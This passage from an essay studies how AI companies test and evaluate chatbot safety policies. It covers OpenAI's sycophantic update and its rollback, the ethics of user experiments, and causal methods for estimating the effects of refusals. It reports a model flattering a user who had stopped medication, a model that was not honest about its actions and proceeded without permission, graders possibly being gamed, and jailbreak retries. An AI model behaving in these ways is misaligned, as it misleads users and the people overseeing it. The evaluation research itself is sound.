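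OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. OpenAI then monitored it for two days, so most of the monitoring came after the full release. Complaints started immediately. ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) records a more dangerous reply. A user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

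By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and on Monday it began restoring a version from late March called GG. That version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been a problem. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often like flattery, so the side effect probably improved these measures. A larger test would not have helped, because more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the update, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned to earn them.

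The company needed to measure flattery separately, for example by grading a random sample of answers from both groups. This was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. But GG already flattered users, so comparing HH with GG alone would have shown only how much flattery HH added. The same problem can affect safety policies. Ten successive changes that each raise wrong refusals by 0.2 percentage points could all pass a 0.3-point limit, yet together they would raise the rate from 1% to 3%. A company should therefore also compare each new policy with a fixed older one.

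### What became of OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even if A/B tests looked good
- add an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates
- give hands-on testing more weight
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests
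- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In July 2025 Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made its fixes, because the company had published only high-level summaries. More evidence has appeared since then.

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy has the best support. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI lacked this kind of live measure in April. However, it had also trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score. If the training and the tests used similar graders, GPT-5 may have learned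 to avoid only the flattery that those graders detect.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deception was on OpenAI's list of blocking problems, so the cancellation is consistent with its promise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a popular model because a few testers disliked its tone.

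OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. Its release notes now announce small changes in style, and a voice update in June 2025 came with a list of known limitations. But the entries for updates to ChatGPT's tone in February and March 2026 describe only improvements, with no limitations. The notes up to August 2026 don't mention an opt-in alpha test, and outsiders can't see how much weight OpenAI now gives to hands-on testing.

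The incentives behind the original decision remain. OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not measure success by time spent but did pay attention to whether users returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

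*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing models by such measures could favour models that keep people coming back without helping them more, for instance by teaching them less in each session. The essay presents this mainly as a future risk, because each test contributes only one yes-or-no decision. But HH did well on daily return, so a company should not let a good return rate outweigh a failed guardrail.

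## The ethics of testing safety policies on users

An A/B test of a safety policy deliberately gives some users a version that may be worse for them. Users on the old version go without any protection the new policy offers during the test, while users on the new version may have harmless requests blocked by a restriction that nobody has shown to be useful. Releasing the policy to everyone at once exposes all users to an untested policy, and the company learns less because it has no comparison group. A company that rejects experiments on ethical grounds therefore still has to justify the untested launch.

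### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute about testing on users concerns an experiment in which Facebook changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people for one week in 2012. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. For comparison groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in these users' own posts. The journal PNAS published the study in June 2014 and Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* a month later.

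The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. But a small average effect doesn't mean that nobody was harmed. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English could be selected, presumably including teenagers and people with depression, and word counts can't show whether any of them felt worse.

The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided that its rules for human research didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human subjects. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed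 the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

According to Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, the backlash led several companies to stop working with academics on experiments. This change may have left users worse off, since a company can keep running experiments without publishing them.

### Do people object to experiments themselves?

Facebook was constantly adjusting its News Feed, and few people would have noticed if it had made the same change for everyone. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to investigate whether people dislike a test even when they accept both of the things it compares. In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Each participant read about one plan: printing the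 checklist on badges, putting it on posters, or assigning patients at random to compare the two. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, badges averaged 3.93, posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

In the studies where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to all patients made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

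Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, gave a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a test that randomly serves one or the other, even if nobody minds experiments. The researchers reanalysed seven of the scenarios by estimating how each person would rate the policy they found less acceptable. That policy scored 3.44 and the experiment 3.48. They also thought the hospital scenario was unfair, because only the participants who read about the experiment learned that the director had a second method and was withholding it from some patients.

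Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) addressed the statistical point in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by having the same 1,955 people rate the two policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, the test scored below people's own less preferred policy. But while 44% ranked the test worst, 37% ranked it best.

Replications haven't settled how general experiment aversion is. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported seven replications with 5,200 people and found too little evidence of a common pattern. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the one direct replication had reproduced the aversion, while the other six changed so many details that nobody could tell why it had weakened. The aversion is probably real in some of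 the original scenarios but may not extend far beyond them.

People's moral judgments can also differ from their choices. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how a programme should encourage poor households to replace old fridges. Only 39% of one group judged an experiment the most moral option, but 72% of a second group chose one when their vote could decide what happened to 200 real households. These voters weren't in the households, and some had a good chance of earning money later from what the experiment revealed. They may have been less willing to be experimented on themselves.

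None of these studies involved chatbots or people in crisis. They suggest that some users will object to a test whatever it compares, but a survey can't show whether those users are right. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Meyer and colleagues feared that policymakers would respond to such objections by abandoning trials or running them in secret. Secrecy is the worse response for an AI company, because users who discover a hidden test have reason to be angry about the secrecy as well as the test.

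### Is anyone really unsure which version is better?

Many ethicists would reject a medical trial that gave some patients a treatment already known to be inferior. They accept randomisation more readily when informed experts are unsure which treatment is better, a condition called *equipoise*.

Companies seem to be in that position with crisis messages. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots with scripted users who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. One chatbot usually stopped suggesting help after the first refusal, while another nearly always kept suggesting it through the tenth. These approaches can't both be best for the same person. Persistence may eventually get someone to call, but it can also alienate them. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people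 who used AI during a mental health crisis, one respondent described a chatbot that "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The respondent never called and went to sleep frustrated.

A company usually thinks the policy it proposes is better, but its confidence isn't evidence, and the doubts of outside experts matter more in judging whether there is real uncertainty. That uncertainty has to concern the actual difference between the two versions. Psychiatrists may not know which of two crisis messages works better, but they know that it is dangerous to tell a suicidal person how much of a medicine would be lethal.

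Another worry in medicine is that random assignment replaces a doctor's judgment about what suits each patient. *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?* describes this concern, as well as some studies in which trial participants did better than other patients. The concern is weaker for chatbots, because a company usually applies one policy to everyone anyway. It would matter if a test overrode a choice someone had made, such as a parent's restrictions on a teenager's account.

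### Accepting the terms of service

Companies can argue that users agreed to product changes when they signed up, and that describing a test in advance would alter the behaviour it measures. These arguments are reasonable for low-risk tests. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that A/B tests on social media usually compare formats or messages and carry minimal risk. It recommends informed consent for tests on sensitive topics, or an explanation afterwards if advance notice would spoil the result.

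Clicking "accept" isn't informed consent, because users learn nothing about the particular test. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that research participants must hear about risks even when they are low. However, a company doesn't get informed consent for a universal launch either, so missing consent is no reason to prefer an untested launch. This is the company's best defense of testing, but it justifies only tests in which the company could defend each version as its policy for everyone. If one version exists only to produce a comparison, users face a risk they otherwise wouldn't, and the company should ask them first.

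An experiment by University of Zurich researchers fails this standard. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. The accounts posed as humans, and some claimed to have lived through trauma. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical but defended open experiments in general. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later study of the AI accounts' tactics, adds that individual consent may not be enough when an experiment affects a whole community. A chatbot company might, for example, consult a patients' group before it tests new answers to medical questions.

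### Vulnerable users and fairness

Children and people in crisis are less able to judge or avoid a risk, which is a good reason to keep them out of experiments. But if a company excludes them from every test, it will later apply the policy to them based on evidence from other people, even though they may be the users a bad policy hurts most. It can't exclude them reliably anyway, because age estimates are sometimes wrong and some people hide their distress. A reasonable compromise is to include vulnerable users only when both versions of the policy keep all of these users' existing protections and clinicians have approved both. The company can test anything riskier on consenting adults first.

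Random assignment also treats similar people differently by chance. The company can reply that everyone had the same chance of getting the worse version, and that launching it universally would have treated more people badly. This defense fails if the company chooses unfairly whom to include in the test. If it tested new restrictions only on free accounts, for instance, those users would bear the risk while paying customers shared the benefit. The people in a test should resemble those the policy will later apply to.

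### Research rules and company practice

Academics who study chatbots work under much stricter rules than companies do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three survey experiments on chatbots and political opinions. Three review bodies approved the research, all participants gave informed consent, and the researchers registered the studies in advance. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), a guide for researchers, advises telling participants about the risks and how researchers will use their data, and says any deception needs explicit approval from an ethics committee. A company can often run a similar comparison on its own users without any of these safeguards.

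In their defence, companies change their products so often that requiring a full ethics review of each test would lead them to release more changes untested. Hospitals face a similar problem, and US rules often don't count their internal improvement projects as research. The difficulty of reviewing every test fully is a reason to match the review to the risk, but it doesn't justify skipping review altogether. A trained employee can approve a test of two refusal wordings for requests about pirated films, while a test involving suicide, minors or medicine should go to independent reviewers.

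### Which comparisons are acceptable

A company could apply these arguments as follows.

| Comparison | Acceptable? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of support for people in distress | Yes | Clinicians approve both, and both offer a route to human help |
| Answering or refusing borderline requests | Yes | Reviewers have judged this kind of request harmless |
| Random order of rollout | Yes | The wait is short, and nobody loses existing protection |
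| Refusing a medicine dose limit, or first asking who the medicine is for | Only after independent review | Neither version gives the limit to someone who has mentioned an overdose |
| Looser restrictions for some teenagers | Only with parents' and teenagers' consent | Adults have tried the change first |
| Answering dangerous requests to fill a comparison group | No | The company uses another method |

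The last row rules out the most direct test of many safety policies. Kireyev points out that an A/B test of a refusal policy means deliberately complying with risky prompts that the policy would refuse. Keeping a comparison group on an old policy has the same problem once the company has concluded that the old answers are dangerous. The company can instead use invented prompts, silent runs or existing logs, but the results will be less certain.

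When a company can only roll out a new safeguard gradually, choosing users at random is a fair way to decide who gets it first. But if the company could protect everyone immediately, it needs a better reason than cleaner data to make some users wait.

### An independent monitoring board

In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is receiving which treatment, but a data monitoring board sees the results for each group while the trial is running. Its members are mostly doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. They meet at intervals set in advance and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. Keeping the interim results from the researchers makes it harder for them to steer the trial towards the answer they want.

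For a test of crisis messages, the board might include a psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who has used a chatbot during a crisis. It would approve the two messages and the stopping rules before launch, then see the harms and benefits for each group. The team that wrote the new message would see only the combined totals.

The board should also ask what the test can show. A user's return to the chatbot doesn't show that a message helped them through a crisis, so a test that measured only whether users returned would put vulnerable people at risk for little useful knowledge.

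Stopping rules for harm should be easier to trigger than those for benefit. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the board compares them when it learns of the tenth serious harm.

| Pause if the new message's group has | Chance of pausing if both messages are equally safe | Chance of pausing if the new message doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 of the 10 cases | 1% | 10% |
| At least 7 of the 10 cases | 17% | 56% |

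A scientist who wanted strong proof might choose the first rule, but it would miss a doubled risk nine times out of ten. The second rule causes more false alarms, which delay the company. The board also has to read the cases, because a message that keeps people talking may lead the company to hear about more harms without causing more. If one message is clearly better, the board should end the test so that everyone can have it.

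The Zurich experiment shows why reviewers need binding power. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*, the university's ethics committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval and that the lead researcher received a warning. An AI company should therefore commit in writing to pause a test whenever the board asks. It also needs automatic pauses, since software can affect thousands of people before a board can meet.

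The board's independence is harder to guarantee. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that an institution's culture can undermine its own ethics board even when formal rules protect the members. Fixed terms and a right to publish disagreements would help. Research ethics boards consider only risks to participants, but a board for AI policies should also consider risks to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a looser filter allowed.

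### Telling users and asking for volunteers

A company can publish a standing notice that it tests safety behaviour, list the protections it never varies, and let users opt out. It can keep the exact wording under test private until the test ends, then publish the results, including the bad ones. Rethinking Clinical Trials summarises a talk in which Meyer suggested telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. This is a good model for a notice, provided that the company really doesn't know which is better. The company should offer the choice in the account settings, well before any crisis, because someone who has just mentioned suicide shouldn't have to read a consent form.

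For riskier or longer tests, the company can recruit a panel of volunteers. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, so their expectations may explain part of the result. The study shows that volunteers will accept quite demanding conditions and report things a company can't see in its logs, such as how much time they spend with other people.

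A company could pay a panel of nurses and security engineers to use an assistant with a stricter safety policy for two months and record the tasks it disrupts, letting them switch back whenever they need to. Such a panel is better suited to questions about ordinary work. It can't replace every live test, because few people will be in crisis while they serve on it.

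## Estimating side effects from logs without an experiment

If a company decides that a live test would be wrong, or wants to study a policy that already applies to everyone, it can still look for side effects in its logs, the stored records of past conversations. Logs are cheap and cover far more people than a volunteer panel. But nobody assigned these people to groups at random, so the company has to find comparisons that are almost as fair as random assignment.

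### Why refused users make a poor comparison

Comparing how often users send another message after a refusal and after an answer can give a misleading estimate of the effect of refusals, because refused and answered users asked for different things. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot innocuous questions and it refuses 50 of them, while another 1,000 ask risky questions and it refuses 500. If 60% of those asking innocuous questions and 30% of those asking risky ones send another message whatever the reply, refusals have no effect on whether users continue. Yet 33% of refused users continue, compared with 50% of answered users.

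The bias can also go the other way. In a small pilot study of how people use chatbots, *MonitrLLM* (2026) found follow-up messages in 80% of coding conversations but only 61.5% of all conversations. A filter that mostly blocks coding requests could therefore seem to make users more persistent.

### How RAW works

Kireyev proposed a way around this problem called RAW ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"). It relies on the fact that chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. For instance, two conversations with the open model Vicuna-13b began with an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The user left after the model refused in one conversation, and continued after it answered in the other. A large log contains many such pairs, which together provide stronger evidence than any single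 pair.

RAW uses these definitions:

- The *treatment*, *T*, is 1 if the model's first reply is a refusal, according to an AI judge, and 0 otherwise.
- The *outcome*, *Y*, is 1 if the user then sends another message, and 0 otherwise.
- The *covariates*, *X*, are 1,024 numbers that represent the meaning of the user's first message, plus a score for how risky a moderation tool considers it.
- The *target effect* is the average effect of refusal on the conversations that the model actually refused, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1]. Here *Y*(1) is what the user would do after a refusal and *Y*(0) what the same user would do after an answer.

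The method depends on two assumptions. Among requests with the same *X*, whether the model refuses must be unrelated to whether the user would have continued anyway. Every kind of request must also have some chance of a refusal and some chance of an answer.

Kireyev leaves out messages with a risk score of 0.01 or less, then trains statistical models to make two predictions. One, *m*(*X*), is the chance that a user continues after an answer. The other, *e*(*X*), is the chance that the chatbot refuses. If the chatbot refused *n* conversations, the estimated effect is

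(1/*n*) × [sum over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*(*X*)) − sum over answered conversations of *w*(*X*) × (*Y* − *m*(*X*))],

where *w*(*X*) = *e*(*X*) / (1 − *e*(*X*)). This is the version in the paper's worked example. The equation in its main text is for a different target, the average effect on all conversations.

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects that prediction using data from users who did get an answer. It gives the most weight to answered requests that the chatbot usually refuses, because those most resemble the refused ones. This estimator is called *doubly robust* because, with enough data, it is right if either the prediction of what users do after an answer or the prediction of how often the chatbot refuses is right.

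In one of Kireyev's examples, users in ten conversations asked GPT-4 Turbo for the same cartoon episode, in which a girl hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once. For one refused user, *m*(*X*) was 0.29, and the user left, which adds −0.29 to the total. The user who got an answer also left, although *m*(*X*) was 0.37. That suggests the predictions are too high for such requests, so this conversation adds about +0.37. The predictions can also be rough, since *e*(*X*) was only 0.50 to 0.56 for a request that the model refused nine times out of ten.

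### What Kireyev found

Kireyev applied RAW to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Some models appear in more than one dataset, so there were 19 model-dataset pairs, 13 of which gave reasonably precise estimates. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The table shows eight of the 13.

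| Model and dataset | Effect of a refusal on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o, extra sample of risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
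| GPT-4.1 mini, extra sample of risky prompts | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, extra sample of risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

The adjustment makes a big difference for some models. For Koala-13b, it shrinks the apparent drop in users' likelihood of continuing after a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3. For GPT-4o mini on risky prompts, it turns an apparent gain of about 2 points into a loss of about 5, though that loss could be chance. A company therefore can't treat the raw gap as an upper limit on the harm.

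The decline across the first three rows may be chance, because the intervals overlap so much, so it doesn't show that users came to mind refusals less. The gap between the two GPT-4o results may also be chance. Kireyev takes that gap as evidence that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who the users are, which seems likely anyway, but the two results are too uncertain to establish it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model whose users appeared noticeably more likely to continue after a refusal, but the interval for this increase includes zero after allowing for users who appear repeatedly. If Kireyev had treated all the model's conversations as independent, the interval would have been narrower, at 6.0 to 10.3 points, and the increase would have looked certain.

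Blank follow-up messages may explain this result. In this pair, 41% of the follow-ups to refusals were blank, compared with at most 5.5% in any other pair. A blank message made the model reply again, and the new reply often contained what it had just refused to write. Kireyev instead attributes the result to unusually persistent users, because 78% of the follow-ups with text retried the refused request or escalated it, for example with a jailbreak. But the share was also 78% across all 13 pairs, so it can't explain why this one stands out.

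### How far to trust the estimates

Something missing from *X* could still affect both the refusal and the user's next step. For example, people who give up quickly might also tend to use a jailbreak phrase that triggers refusals but that the 1,024 numbers don't capture. For four of the seven clear losses, Kireyev calculates that a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched requests to account for the result. This is fairly reassuring for these datasets, but the risk is greater in a product whose model also reads stored memories or a user's standing instructions, because identical messages may then be quite different requests.

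A user who leaves a conversation after a refusal may try again in another one. In the three largest datasets, about four in five matched pairs came from the same internet address, so many people had sent nearly the same prompt in two conversations. In one pair, a user asked GPT-4 Turbo the same question about a war game twice within a month. The user left the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. If the refusal came first, the user who seemed to have given up had tried again in a new chat. A company that can identify its users should check whether they return to the task in another conversation.

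The choice of AI judge matters less. When Kireyev relabelled the refusals using only a second judge, six of the seven losses remained clear. The exception was Vicuna-13b, whose estimated loss fell from 7.1 points to 1.8.

A company can infer little about its own product today from the size of the losses, because the conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, the newest model is GPT-4.1 mini, and the users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on free research sites. Kireyev suggests that companies run RAW on their own logs. The AI judge costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

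But RAW works badly when a model nearly always refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and nearly half of those risky prompts had a predicted chance of refusal above 90%, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. Newer models may often have this problem, since the ones Jordan tested usually refused the same harmless prompts when given them again.

Finally, another message indicates engagement, not welfare, and most follow-ups to refusals were renewed attempts to get the same thing. The sample also includes requests that a model ought to refuse, and the policy has worked if someone who wants help with a crime gives up. A company interested in side effects should therefore restrict the analysis to requests its policy allows.

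### Logging what the model might have said

A company that runs its own model can estimate how likely the model was to refuse a request. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose saving the model's full input and using it to generate extra replies that no user receives. If the model refuses in 8 of 20 extra replies, the chance of a refusal was about 40%. The company can then compare refused and answered users whose requests had the same chance of refusal.

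This handles hidden factors much better than RAW. The extra replies come from the same model with the same input, so their refusal rate reflects everything that influenced the model, including things the analyst never measured. But the company needs the exact model version and settings, and has to store sensitive conversations in full. It also needs many extra replies when refusals are rare, because 20 replies to a request that the model refuses 2% of the time will contain no refusal about two times in three.

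A safety classifier usually gives the same text the same score every time, so the company can't rely on random variation in its decisions. It can instead use a *regression discontinuity*, which compares requests that scored just above the blocking threshold with those just below it. A request scoring 0.71 is probably much like one scoring 0.69. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) used this approach on more than 412 million online comments to study how hiding or deleting comments affects behaviour. The resulting estimate applies only to borderline cases. These are often the cases of most interest for false positives, but they exclude harmless requests that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

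### Before and after a known launch date

RAW estimates the effect of a single refusal. To estimate the effect of a policy that reached everyone on a known date, a company can use an *interrupted time series*. The company measures an outcome every day or week before and after the launch, projects the earlier trend forward, and compares the projection with what happened. Researchers have used this design to study public health measures, including warnings on antidepressants. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates it on Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events were about 11% lower after the ban than projected from the earlier trend.

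The usual regression is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃(*t* − *L*)*D* + error,

where *Y* is the outcome in week *t*, *L* is the launch week, and *D* is 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards. The table applies it to the medicine-dose rule, with invented figures for the share of carers who ask again within an hour. The launch is in week 20.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
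| β₀ | Level in week 0 | 8% |
| β₁ | Weekly change before the launch | +0.05 points |
| β₂ | Jump at the launch | +1.5 points |
| β₃ | Change in the weekly trend after the launch | −0.1 points |

The estimated effect *k* weeks after the launch is β₂ + β₃*k*. Here it starts at 1.5 points and shrinks to 0.5 points after ten weeks, perhaps because carers learn to explain who the medicine is for. Comparing the average before the launch with the average over weeks 20 to 30 would show a rise of 1.8 points, but the policy accounts for only 1.0 of those points on average. The other 0.8 comes from the trend that was already under way.

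The (*t* − *L*) term is easy to get wrong. The 2016 tutorial printed *t* alone, an error that Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected in 2020. In the original equation, β₂ measures the gap between the two trend lines in week 0 instead of at the launch. If a policy causes a jump of 2 points in week 20 and then adds 0.1 points a week, the original equation gives a β₂ of zero, which a careless reader would take to mean that there was no jump.

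The company's plan should state whether it expects a jump, a gradual change or both, and should allow for seasonal patterns such as school holidays. The company should also avoid changing its refusal detector during the launch week, because the measured jump would then include the difference between the old and new detectors.

Neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other. *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series* models this by making each day's error depend partly on the previous day's, with a correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a company can estimate an average about as precisely from 90 days of data as from 30 independent days. An analysis that ignores this correlation will understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

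One easy check is to repeat the analysis as if the policy had started on earlier dates, when nothing happened. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of a policy on the Chinese platform Weibo, estimated that comment volume fell by 61.7% after the policy began. The researchers repeated the analysis for 19 earlier dates and found that comment volume often changed a lot without the policy. Judged against those dates, the fall had a p-value of 0.20, so it is weak evidence of an effect.

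### Products that change at different times

A time series can't separate a policy's effects from those of anything else that happened around the launch, so it helps to have a comparison group that the policy didn't reach. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a writing tool that the petition site Change.org introduced in some countries before others. The trend in petition outcomes seemed to improve once the site began testing the tool, but it improved in the comparison countries too. Someone who looked only at the countries with the tool might have attributed the improvement to it.

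*Difference-in-differences* turns this idea into a calculation:

effect = (change where the policy applies) − (change where it doesn't).

Say a company adds a stricter malware filter to its coding tool in March but leaves its chat assistant unchanged until June. Between February and April, the share of security engineers who stop using the coding tool each month rises from 4% to 7%, while the share who stop using the chat assistant rises from 3% to 4.5%. The filter's estimated effect is the difference between these increases, 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 percentage points.

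This estimate is right only if the two products would have changed by the same amount without the filter, an assumption called *parallel trends*. The assumption would fail if a rival released a cheaper coding tool in March. Similar trends before March would make it more plausible but can't prove it, because it is about what would have happened afterwards without the filter. The estimate can also be wrong if blocked engineers take their questions to the chat assistant, because the filter then affects the comparison group too.

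When the chat assistant gets the filter in June, the company can make a second estimate, but the coding tool is no longer a clean comparison. Imagine that the filter drives away 1.5 points of the chat assistant's engineers, while the March change is still driving away another 1 point of the coding tool's. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.5, a third of the true effect. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that the classical methods fail when changes start at different times. The company can compare each product only with those that haven't changed yet, or use one of the newer methods that Roth, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2023) review in *What’s Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*

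Randomising the launch dates is better still. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that the standard method then gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the policy's effects. Two products are too few for this to help much, but a company could randomise the order in which 40 countries get the filter.

When a model compares several groups of users, analysts can also mistake a group's coefficient for its total change. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), which examines activity on the programming site Stack Overflow around the launch of ChatGPT, uses one group as the reference and reports the other groups' coefficients as differences from it. In a similar model of refusals with ordinary users as the reference, if their wrong refusals jump by 1 point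 and the coefficient for nurses is 2, nurses' wrong refusals jump by 3 points. A coefficient of zero would mean that nurses had the same jump as ordinary users, which could still be large.

### When a new model arrives on the same day

Companies often change a safety policy and release a new model at the same time. In a time series, β₂ and β₃ then measure the combined effect of both changes, as does the difference-in-differences estimate if only one product gets the new model. If a stricter filter lowers retention by 1.5 points but a better model raises it by 2, the filter will seem to have raised retention by half a point. Giving the new model to both products solves this only if the model affects their users equally.

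When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it also introduced a new way of handling risky requests and removed GPT-4o, which many users loved. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses an interrupted time series to study posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Posts had been slowly becoming more positive before the release. They changed only slightly right after it, then slowly became more negative. Interviewees and survey respondents complained about GPT-5's personality as well as its guardrails, so we can't tell from the reversal how much of the damage the safety changes did.

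Even the reversal is uncertain. Lee and colleagues collected the forum's highest-rated and newest posts in late 2025, then added others by the same users. The earlier part of the series may therefore contain a larger share of popular posts, whose mood could have been different regardless of what OpenAI did.

OpenAI used an offline test to separate the effect of the policy from other differences between models. It trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, then compared their replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The version with the new training answered ambiguous requests more safely. Among safe answers, its replies to harmless and ambiguous requests were also slightly more helpful. This is much better evidence about the policy than a comparison of GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways. But AI graders and human reviewers judged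 the replies, so the test can't show how users would have reacted.

To see how a policy change affects users, a company can release the new model under the old policy and change the policy a few weeks later. If safety requires launching both at once, the company can still run RAW on the new model's logs, because RAW compares replies from a single model. Suppose the release raises refusals of legitimate security questions from 2% to 5%, and each refusal makes users 10 percentage points less likely to continue. The extra refusals would then reduce the share who continue by about 0.3 points, if the newly refused users react like those who were already being refused.

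## Measuring whether users are better or worse off

Chatbot logs record how people use the product but not how their lives go afterwards, so even a reliable estimate of how a policy changes usage doesn't show whether the policy left users worse off.

### Four different outcomes

Suppose someone tells a chatbot every night that they can't sleep and feel hopeless, and a new policy makes the chatbot suggest seeing a doctor. The company could judge the policy by any of four outcomes.

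| Outcome | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Response quality | Did the answer follow the policy? | Ratings by clinicians or AI graders |
| Satisfaction | Did the user like the answer? | Thumbs ratings, pop-up surveys |
| Engagement | Did the user keep using the product? | Messages, return visits |
| Welfare | Did the user's life go better? | Follow-up surveys, interviews, health records |

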